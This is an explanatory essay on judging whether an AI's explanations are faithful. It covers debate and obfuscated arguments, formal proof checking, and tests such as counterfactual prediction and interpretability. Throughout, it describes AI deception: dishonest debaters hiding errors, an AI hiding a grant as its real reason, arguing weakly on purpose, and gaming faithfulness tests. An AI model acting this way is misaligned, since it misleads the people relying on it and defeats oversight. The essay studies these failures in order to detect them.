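Some conclusions depend on many small reasons rather than a few main ones. Suppose an AI predicts whether a patient will need intensive care from 1,000 small signs, of which 540 point to yes and 460 to no. Each sign shifts the log-odds by 0.05. The 80 extra signs for yes add up to 4, which makes the odds about 55 to 1. Any three of the signs for yes would, on their own, only move the probability from 50% to 54%.

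An explanation that named the three most striking signs would sound sensible to a doctor but would not be a faithful simplification, because the odds would still be about 47 to 1 if those signs were missing.

The AI could still give a short and accurate account of how the evidence adds up. It could say that 540 of 1,000 roughly equal signs point to yes, that no single sign matters much, and that the answer would reverse only if more than 40 of those 540 actually pointed to no. The doctor could then predict that one corrected test result won't change the answer, but still wouldn't know what is wrong with the patient.

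The doctor could also check this account without reading all of it. If the signs do not favor yes, at least 40 of the 540 must be wrong, so a sign picked at random has at least a 7.4% chance of being wrong. Checking 38 at random would find a wrong one about 95% of the time.

This works only if the doctor can check each sign separately and the signs simply add up. In many real judgments, one sign changes the meaning of another. Irving and colleagues raised this problem for debate, which follows one line of argument at a time. One debater can summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. That works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but the researchers weren't sure it works otherwise.

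The considerations may also not exist in a form that people can read. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) points out that experts are often right to be 90% confident of something even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts make the reasoning short, and the expert trusts those concepts because of experience rather than a proof from simpler principles. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that reasoning that is short for an AI may be too long for it ever to write out in steps that people could judge.

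In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. An explanation based on those human ideas would describe the early layers better than the deeper ones.

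### Obfuscated arguments

If an AI writes out its reasoning in steps that people can judge, the result may be far too long to read. Debate was supposed to help, since an opponent would point to the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

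Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says it has smaller prime factors and supports this with a standard test that detects such numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater says it has none. He picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof that the test works must contain a mistake, and that he can't find it either.

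Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried about physics problems, such as one about icebergs. For every physics question they were studying, they could construct a false argument that looked like an honest one.

To build an argument whose errors are hard to locate, a debater starts with the answer he has to defend and looks for a related claim strong enough to support it. The claim should probably be true if his answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the answer follows from this claim, then defends the claim in the same way, using another claim. After many repetitions he has probably relied on several false claims, but neither he nor his opponent knows which they are.

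Knowing that a debater reached the answer some other way isn't enough to identify these arguments because, as Barnes and Christiano note, the same is often true of honest debaters. An expert who used intuition or a shortcut has to build a longer argument for the judge, so even the honest argument is partly a post-hoc explanation.

Honest arguments can also be fragile. Barnes and Christiano laid out an honest physics argument in which about 30 steps made up less than half of the total, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step. If an argument has 100 essential steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

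Checking steps at random helps only if there are many mistakes to find. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and a judge checks 20 at random. The chance of finding the false step is 20/1,000, or 2%. If 50 of the steps are false, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (950/1,000)²⁰ ≈ 64%

To have a 95% chance of finding a mistake, a judge would have to check 950 steps in the first case and 57 in the second. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check nearly all of it, or robust enough to be right unless many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

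### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the false step. One AI, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns points for pointing out errors in Bob's estimates, with more points for bigger errors.

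Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the false part the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most about one point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake.

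An honest Alice wins because the points grow with each round and a person makes the final judgment. Bob can understate his estimates for a while, but eventually he must give an accurate one or a person will contradict him. At that point Alice earns more than she has lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works under two main assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every smaller question she raises, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probability of individual claims have little effect on the conclusion. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Even if one sixth of all the studies were worthless, at least half would still support the drug.

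The procedure rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the procedure can't distinguish a correct unstable argument from a false one. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on imprecise human judgments and would fail if a few of them were slightly off.

The guarantee also covers Alice's answers only on average, not individually. Bob may need much more computation than Alice. If Alice splits each claim into q parts, the bound on his computation includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two parts and more than 10 billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the coauthors found the mistake, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

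### How much would people have to check?

In a newer version of debate, Bob can reject a fragile argument outright. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI, again called Alice, that claims most of the published research in some field supports an assumption in her paper. If she says that two thirds of the papers support it when no majority does, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one of her two thirds at random, with at least a one in four chance ((1/6)/(2/3)) of finding a misdescribed paper. If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

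The same calculation works for the other arguments in this section:

| Argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with 1,000 essential steps | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 |
| 1,000 steps with room for error | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 57 |
| 540 of 1,000 signs point to yes | 40 of 540 | 7.4% | 38 |
| Two thirds of a large literature agrees | A quarter of those that agree | 25% | 11 |
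| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 of 50 | 2% | 48 |

Claims often need further claims to support them, and each added level multiplies the reduction in checking. With three levels of 99 claims each, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks. If each level is as robust as the two-thirds majority, one run of the debate has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching Alice, so about 300 runs would catch her 99% of the time.

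Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure that uses people only to answer yes-or-no questions can do fundamentally better. A fragile argument therefore needs about as many checks as it has essential steps. Doing better would require more information from people, such as the reasons for their answers.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic figure by assuming debaters of unlimited ability. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a computation with a million steps, the judge has to read about 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. Debate therefore needs little human time when someone can find the mistake, but obfuscated arguments are a problem because nobody can find it.

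All of these results also assume that people answer the final small questions correctly. The people who judged debates for Carro and colleagues were often wrong, although they were judging much broader questions than those at the end of a long debate. A 2026 analysis by Voudouris and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, found that a dishonest debater may be able to win by exploiting judges' systematic mistakes. A more varied group of judges might reduce this risk.

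### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can get around the sampling problem by having a computer check every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition that makes this possible, which goes back about a century to David Hilbert. A formal proof is a list of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom (an agreed starting point) or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from "A" and "A implies B". Checking a step takes no insight, so a program can do it.

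Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them. An obfuscated argument can't pass a working kernel, which checks every step even in a very long proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A person reading one line per second without a break would need about 150 days to read it.

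In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. A reader checking a few steps would probably miss such a small mistake.

A formal proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel, the program that checks the proof, works. In 2026, AI became good at finding bugs in kernels. Trail of Bits, a security company, found one that made a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look as if Lean had checked it. Lean's developers have since fixed it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that users can now recheck a proof with several independent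 kernels. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision, and also wrote a formal proof that the kernel's checking method is consistent. The main remaining risk is a bug in the software that runs the kernel, so there is also a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share the same bug.

Mathematicians soon used this kernel to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who supervised the kernel's creation, writes that he had not seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

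The formal statement also has to mean what people think it means. Suppose an AI tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its code defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. That makes the theorem trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof as valid, but it would not prove the intended claim. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it. Someone has to read the definitions and the final statement, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

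### What the proof leaves unexplained

Lean checks the code, not the paper that comes with it. The paper is meant to simplify the argument in the code, but it could misdescribe that argument, skip the idea that makes it work, or give a different argument that contains a mistake. The theorem would still be true. Readers can ignore the paper if they only want to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to rely on it to learn why.

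Neither document shows how the AI found the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the model's instructions and a summary of its attempts. OpenAI called these summaries reasoning traces, a name Leech and colleagues think is misleading. For the other proofs, nobody outside the company can compare the published argument with the search that led to it.

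Mathematicians have long wanted more from a proof than the fact that a theorem is true. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis says he never wrote down his own best theorem. Its proof seemed obvious to him one morning, but he had already left academia and founded a startup, so he only mentioned the result on a slide. Someone who trusts the proof checker Lean about a theorem they can't follow has a proof, but not the understanding Bessis had.

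OpenAI's release raised similar concerns. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, mentions the complaint that the proofs don't provide insight. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, says that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic, and is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could use them to do new things. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well.

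His point suggests a way to test whether a paper explains its proof. If the paper has kept what makes a difference, a mathematician who has read it should be able to say which assumptions the result needs and what would happen if one were dropped, or use the same idea on a related problem. Lean could then check the mathematician's answer, so the test wouldn't depend on how clear the paper seemed to the reader.

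Formal checking can also help people understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own difficult proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), the team used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle that Lean had helped people get through. In that project, a team of people worked through the argument. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but worry that rushing to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

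### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

People can sometimes learn from an AI without an explanation in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach leading chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's internal activity during the continuation it chose with its activity during worse ones it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in that activity that was consistently stronger in the chosen continuation, and treated it as a concept. To keep concepts simple, they preferred directions that involved as few parts of the network as possible.

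The researchers tested whether each of these directions represented a concept that could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and dropped the concept if the weaker version didn't learn to use it in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because those concepts appeared just as clearly in games between people.

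Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions with the moves it predicted would follow, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
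|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is better evidence of learning than a rating of how convincing AlphaZero's solutions were. The grandmasters had to find moves in positions they hadn't seen, without AlphaZero's help, so simply trusting the program wouldn't have helped them. The teaching probably informed them.

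It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the weaker AlphaZero, they compared it with a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved much less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. With only four players and about 50 puzzles in each round, some of the improvement may also be due to chance or to easier puzzles. The study didn't follow the players into tournament games, so it doesn't show whether they used the ideas there.

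The puzzles also show how easily a verbal description could leave out what matters. In one of them, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, which tempts the opponent to push a pawn forward one square. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. The sacrifice leaves AlphaZero with the better position because the pawn has moved, and AlphaZero would otherwise be losing. Someone who learned only that it is sometimes worth giving up the queen for active pieces would have a true and memorable lesson, but would lose the game by not luring the pawn forward first.

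Schut and colleagues warned that their best description of this concept might not capture all of it. Professional Go players have had a similar experience. In *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, one player says that learning from AI is more about developing an intuition than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says that even the best players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the AI's moves.

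## How could a person tell a faithful simplification from a rationalization?

No single test separates a faithful simplification from a rationalization, and how clear an explanation feels is almost no help. People can test whether the explanation predicts the AI's other answers, and researchers can sometimes compare it with what happened inside the model. Most other tests check whether the answer or the argument for it is sound. That is often what a person needs to know, but an answer can pass these tests even if the AI reached it for reasons other than the ones it gave.

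### Why the feeling of understanding misleads

A good explanation usually makes people feel that things have fallen into place. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that both scientists and laypeople take this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct. Alchemists surely had it, and so did the ancient physician Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Darwin also found his account of the origin of species very satisfying, and he was right, so the feeling comes with both true and false explanations.

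Trout attributes the feeling of understanding partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight, people's tendency to think they could have predicted something once they know how it turned out. An AI that gives its answer and its reasons together invites hindsight, because the reader never finds out whether the reasons alone would have led them to that answer. Trout criticizes the feeling, not understanding itself. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* discusses accounts that identify understanding with abilities such as answering questions and making predictions, which people can check.

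The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how much people can overestimate their ability to explain things they feel they understand. In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote out step by step how four of them worked, and when they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. This illusion of explanatory depth was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found it in experts as well as beginners.

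Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered gaps in their understanding by writing explanations, but someone who reads an AI's explanation doesn't have to write one. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when something is explained to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people tend to feel that they know whatever they can easily look up. A reader could put the explanation away and try to reconstruct it, but this tests only the reader's understanding, and it's possible to understand a rationalization perfectly.

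Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that nobody has time to investigate everything, so people treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal to stop. Anyone who can produce a false sense of clarity can therefore make people stop before they find the flaw. Dishonest explainers have an advantage because a story can be neater when it doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the scores that bureaucracies use to sum up complicated values. Nguyen also points out that environments can exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. Training that rewards an AI for winning approval might have this effect.

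According to Nguyen, Trout recommends that people largely ignore the feeling and rely on prediction and testing. Nguyen objects that this suits scientific communities, which can take decades, better than a person who has to decide today. The objection holds for most everyday questions, but it is weaker when a mistake would be serious and there is time to run a few tests.

Readers may not notice when an explanation is false on purpose. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to choose a headline. The assistants responded in 11 styles, two of which required the model to give a deliberately false explanation for its suggestion. When participants rated each response separately, the styles did not differ significantly in how sensible, useful or trustworthy they seemed, and average ratings were close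 to 4 out of 5. When participants ranked responses side by side, they put the false explanations below the ordinary ones, but above a response in which the assistant gave no reasons and only claimed to have thought carefully.

People usually see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are probably closer to real life. But a headline has no right answer, and the participants reported their trust without having to act on it. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge may be wrong. The false explanations may have ranked lower because they were odd or irrelevant, not because participants recognized them as false.

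### A bridge repair

Suppose an engineer is responsible for an old steel bridge with a cracked girder. The usual repair is to bolt a plate over the crack. An AI that has analyzed two years of readings from 300 sensors instead recommends replacing one of the bearings, the supports that let the girder slide as it expands and contracts with temperature. It explains that this bearing has rusted and no longer slides, so the girder can't shorten in cold weather, and the resulting tension pulls the crack open. The engineer understands this explanation, but she can't follow the full analysis, which combined thousands of simulated loads.

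The explanation could be a faithful simplification. But if her request mentioned a government grant for replacing bearings, the AI might have chosen the bearing because of the grant and then found a good engineering reason for the choice.

### Predicting the AI's other answers

Mayne and colleagues judged explanations by how well they help predict a model's other answers, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people in Morocco rarely eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

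Chen and colleagues had models write follow-up questions. People decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers compared it with the model's actual answer. The two matched about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would have matched 50% of the time. Explanations implied an answer to fewer than 60% of the follow-up questions. An explanation too vague to imply any answer can't fail this test, so the researchers also measured the variety of questions each explanation covered.

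An explanation's precision (how often its implied answers matched the model's) was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found it. The correlation was between 0.01 and 0.02, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Checking an explanation's implied answers against the model's actual answers therefore gives a person information that its plausibility does not.

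Chen and colleagues also made models justify an answer they had not chosen, and precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%. So the test can detect a justification unrelated to the model's own view. These justifications were easy to detect, though, because they contradicted what the model would normally answer. A rationalization of an answer the model really gave will usually fit its other answers better.

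People benefit much less from explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Strong AI predictors gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy, and weak ones gained about 30. The mostly positive results of Mayne and colleagues also came from AI predictors, so a person may need an AI's help to predict a model's answers from its explanations.

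Some of Hong and Roth's participants predicted correctly by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its earlier answer. Others were right at first but changed their minds because of a detail in the explanation that made no difference to GPT-4. Accuracy was lowest when the follow-up question changed a basic assumption, at 36% before participants read the explanation and 40% after. Those are the cases in which people most need to know what the AI will do.

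For the bridge, the engineer could write down her predictions and then give the AI altered versions of the problem. If the bearing is really the reason, the AI should stop recommending a new one when the sensors show it sliding normally, and should keep recommending one when she halves the traffic or deletes the mention of the grant. She should use fresh sessions so that the AI can't just stay consistent with its earlier answers.

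Predictions that the AI will change its recommendation are the most informative. Suppose it recommends a new bearing in 70% of such cases, whatever the details. Someone who always guessed "bearing" would by luck get at least nine out of ten right 15% of the time, but someone who predicted a different recommendation in three cases would get all three right less than 3% of the time (0.3³).

She should also alter facts that the explanation doesn't stress. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict whether breast cancer would return, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor if the altered fact was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the tumor's degree of malignancy, which influenced the models most, made no such difference. The researchers also checked whether the explanations concealed a reliance on sex or race, and mostly found no sign of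 it.

An unfaithful explanation can pass this test, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 would, and a model could hide its reasons behind a consistent false explanation. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognized that it was being evaluated. Developers can also train models to pass, as Hase and Potts did. They found that larger models weren't more faithful before training but improved more with it. Such training may make explanations more accurate, but it also makes passing weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model may have learned only to satisfy the test.

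If the AI's explanation is right, the crack in the bridge should open on a cold night with the road closed. If it does, the bearing is probably to blame. But that would be true even if the AI had recommended replacing the bearing because of the grant, so this tests the diagnosis without showing whether the AI was candid.

### Asking for the opposite argument

Yudkowsky's clever arguer could have made an equally good case for either box. If the AI can argue just as well for the plate, the engineer learns little from finding its argument for the bearing convincing.

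Suppose the AI can make a convincing case for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. An engineer who thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right should become only 60% sure after hearing a convincing case, because it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the AI could make a convincing case for only 10% of wrong answers, hearing one would multiply the odds by nine, and she could be 90% sure.

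Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that models will justify answers they didn't choose, and Sharma and colleagues' participants seemed to judge explanations better when they could compare several. But neither experiment tested whether asking a model to argue the opposite case helps a person tell if it gave its real reasons, so the evidence for this method is indirect.

If a person asks an AI to argue against its own recommendation, a weak case might only mean that the AI didn't argue as well as it could. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and an AI could argue badly on purpose to get its first recommendation accepted. It would be better to ask a new instance that hasn't been shown the first recommendation. A strong opposing case doesn't show that the recommendation was wrong, since some decisions are close.

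A fresh copy might argue for the plate by saying that heavier trucks now use the bridge, that this kind of weld often cracks under repeated loads, and that many stiff bearings do no harm. The engineer may not be able to tell which case is better, but she can now see that the two differ on whether the crack opens when trucks cross or when the temperature drops, and she can measure that.

### Answering before reading

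Zhou's AI judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. It could see the proposed answer in both cases. According to Zhou, the judge was able to solve these problems but was anchored by the proposed answer.

A judge that settles on its own answer independently, and accepts only answers that match it, will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Therefore

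false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. Its actual rate of 71.9% shows that it wasn't working independently when told to recompute.

The same formula shows why the method fails when the judge can't solve the problem. Zhou also had models judge computer programs, each time choosing the judge's favorite out of up to 16, and compared the share of chosen programs the judge accepted with the share that worked. When a very small judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, answered first, the gap between the two shares grew slightly, from 59 to 64 percentage points. For a larger judge, answering first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23.

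Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related methods on people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with these methods than when they saw the suggestion with an explanation from the start. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard.

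Palod and colleagues had participants who thought they knew the answer to a science problem write it down before seeing the AI's. When no explanation was shown, these participants judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for people who couldn't solve the problem. The participants who answered first also knew more to begin with, so answering first may not explain the difference.

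The engineer's own answer would probably be the usual plate. If so, her disagreement with the AI wouldn't show which of them was wrong. But she can answer a smaller question that she is able to solve, such as how far a working bearing should move. Steel changes length by about 12 millionths per degree Celsius, so for a 40-meter girder and a drop of 30 degrees

movement = 0.000012 × 40,000 mm × 30 ≈ 14 mm

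Before reading the AI's analysis, she can also decide how little the bearing would have to move to convince her that it has seized. This protects her from hindsight bias, but even if her answer matches the AI's, she learns nothing about how the AI reached its answer.

### Asking for more detail

Asking people to spell out a step can reveal that they don't understand it, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants learned about themselves. But an AI can nearly always come up with more detail, whether or not it used the step. If a user asked Claude to expand the step where it carries the 1, Claude could explain that 6 and 9 make 15, so the 5 goes in the ones column and the 1 in the tens column. The arithmetic would be correct, but the explanation would not describe what Claude did.

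Asking questions tests only the parts of the argument that a person chooses to examine, so it can easily miss a single false step. There is also little evidence that questions help in practice, since they made no difference in Khan and colleagues' debates.

The engineer will do best to ask about steps that matter to the conclusion and that end in something she can check. If she asks how the AI knows that the bearing has seized, it might reply that the bearing moved 1 mm over the winter. She can compare this with the 14 mm she worked out, and someone can measure it at the bridge. If she asks how it knows that the tension is strong enough to make the crack grow, it will refer her to the simulations, and asking for more detail will only bring more simulations.

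When a conclusion rests on a calculation that can't be shortened, a faithful simplification should make that clear. There is some reason to suspect an AI that offers a neat explanation every time a person asks, though a model could also learn to sound modest without being faithful.

### Looking inside the model

The most direct way to check whether an explanation is faithful is to compare it with the model's internal computation. Such a comparison led Anthropic's researchers to doubt Claude's account of how it does addition.

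For the bridge, researchers could find the part of the model that represents the grant and suppress it. If the AI then recommended the plate, its explanation must have left out a deciding factor. If the recommendation stayed the same, the researchers would have ruled out only the grant, because the AI could still have been influenced by something they hadn't thought of or their tools couldn't detect.

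Giving the engineer all of the model's parameters wouldn't help either. Chen and colleagues point out that the full list would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but people couldn't learn anything from it. Someone has to translate the computation into terms the engineer can use, and she then has to trust the translation.

She also can't run this test herself, because she would need access to the model's internals, which many developers don't publish, and specialists to interpret them. She would instead rely on a report from the developer or an outside auditor.

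### Judging the explainer

People constantly depend on knowledge they don't have themselves. Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that even scientists may have large gaps in their understanding, and that science succeeds partly because they learn to draw on what others understand.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how to do this well in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). His problem concerns a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject for herself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

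- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

A novice can't judge an expert's technical arguments directly, but Goldman suggests that she might notice which expert has a ready answer to every objection. With an AI, this is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, because language models can write fluently about nearly everything and their training may have rewarded them for sounding convincing. It is stronger when the AIs have to produce evidence that she can check, as the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment did with verified quotes.

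Agreement is evidence only if the other experts would have noticed a mistake. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. One approval then triples the odds that a recommendation is right. Approval from a second such reviewer who works independently triples them again, to nine times the original. But if the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the odds stay at three times the original, and adding more such reviewers doesn't change them. Goldman makes the same point about followers who believe whatever their guru believes.

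AI critics can make the same mistakes without copying each other. On 117 problems, Zhou's three judges all accepted a wrong answer after training, though none had been fooled before. If the engineer asks a second AI to review the first, the second may have learned from much the same text and accept the same explanations. A colleague who favors a different method, or a measurement taken on the bridge, is a more independent check.

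Qualifications can carry over to AI if someone tests the system on the relevant work. A high score on engineering exam questions is weak evidence of how well a system handles old bridges, and a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The assessors also need a way to know the right answers without relying on similar models.

An AI's training can bias it, and its developer has interests of its own, though the AI has no consulting fees to protect. The engineer can investigate bias more thoroughly in an AI than in a person. She can run the AI a hundred times when it has been told about the grant and a hundred times when it hasn't, whereas a human consultant can't forget about the grant. She can also vary which repair she seems to prefer, to see whether the AI is just agreeing with her.

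Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence. A novice who can't follow astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it. This evidence is also useful for judging an AI, which can build up a long record quickly, provided that people can see the outcomes. When crews take out old bearings, anyone can see whether they had seized. But if 85% of bearings that old have seized, always guessing "seized" would get about 42 of 50 right, so an AI that got 46 right did only slightly better. It may take decades to find out whether a new bearing stops a crack from growing, and by then the AI will have changed.

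A good track record also shows only that the AI tends to be right. To learn whether it gives its real reasons, someone would have to separately track how accurate its explanations are, for instance by repeating Mayne and colleagues' experiment on bridges.

### Which tests check the answer and which check the reasons?

The tests differ in whether they check the answer, the argument for it or the AI's account of how it reached the answer.

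| Test | Is the answer right? | Do the stated reasons support it? | Are they the AI's real reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's other answers | No | No | Partly, since other reasons might give the same answers |
| Ask for the opposite argument | No | Partly, by bringing out evidence the AI omitted | No |
| Answer before reading | Yes, if the person can solve the problem | No | No |
| Ask for more detail | Only if the steps settle it | Yes, for the steps a person checks | No |
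| Look inside the model | No | No | Yes, as far as the tools can see |
| Judge the explainer | Yes, on average | No | Only if someone has tested its explanations |

If the engineer's predictions about the AI all come true but the crack stays shut on the coldest night of the year, the explanation was probably faithful and the diagnosis was probably wrong. She should keep the old bearing for now and find out what the AI misunderstood.

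Suppose the crack does open in the cold and the bearing has hardly moved, but the AI recommends the plate whenever she deletes the mention of the grant. She should still replace the bearing, because her evidence for it no longer depends on the AI. Considering the grant may even have been sensible, but the AI left it out of its explanation. On the next bridge, where there is no grant, the AI might recommend a plate for a crack that a seized bearing is pulling open.
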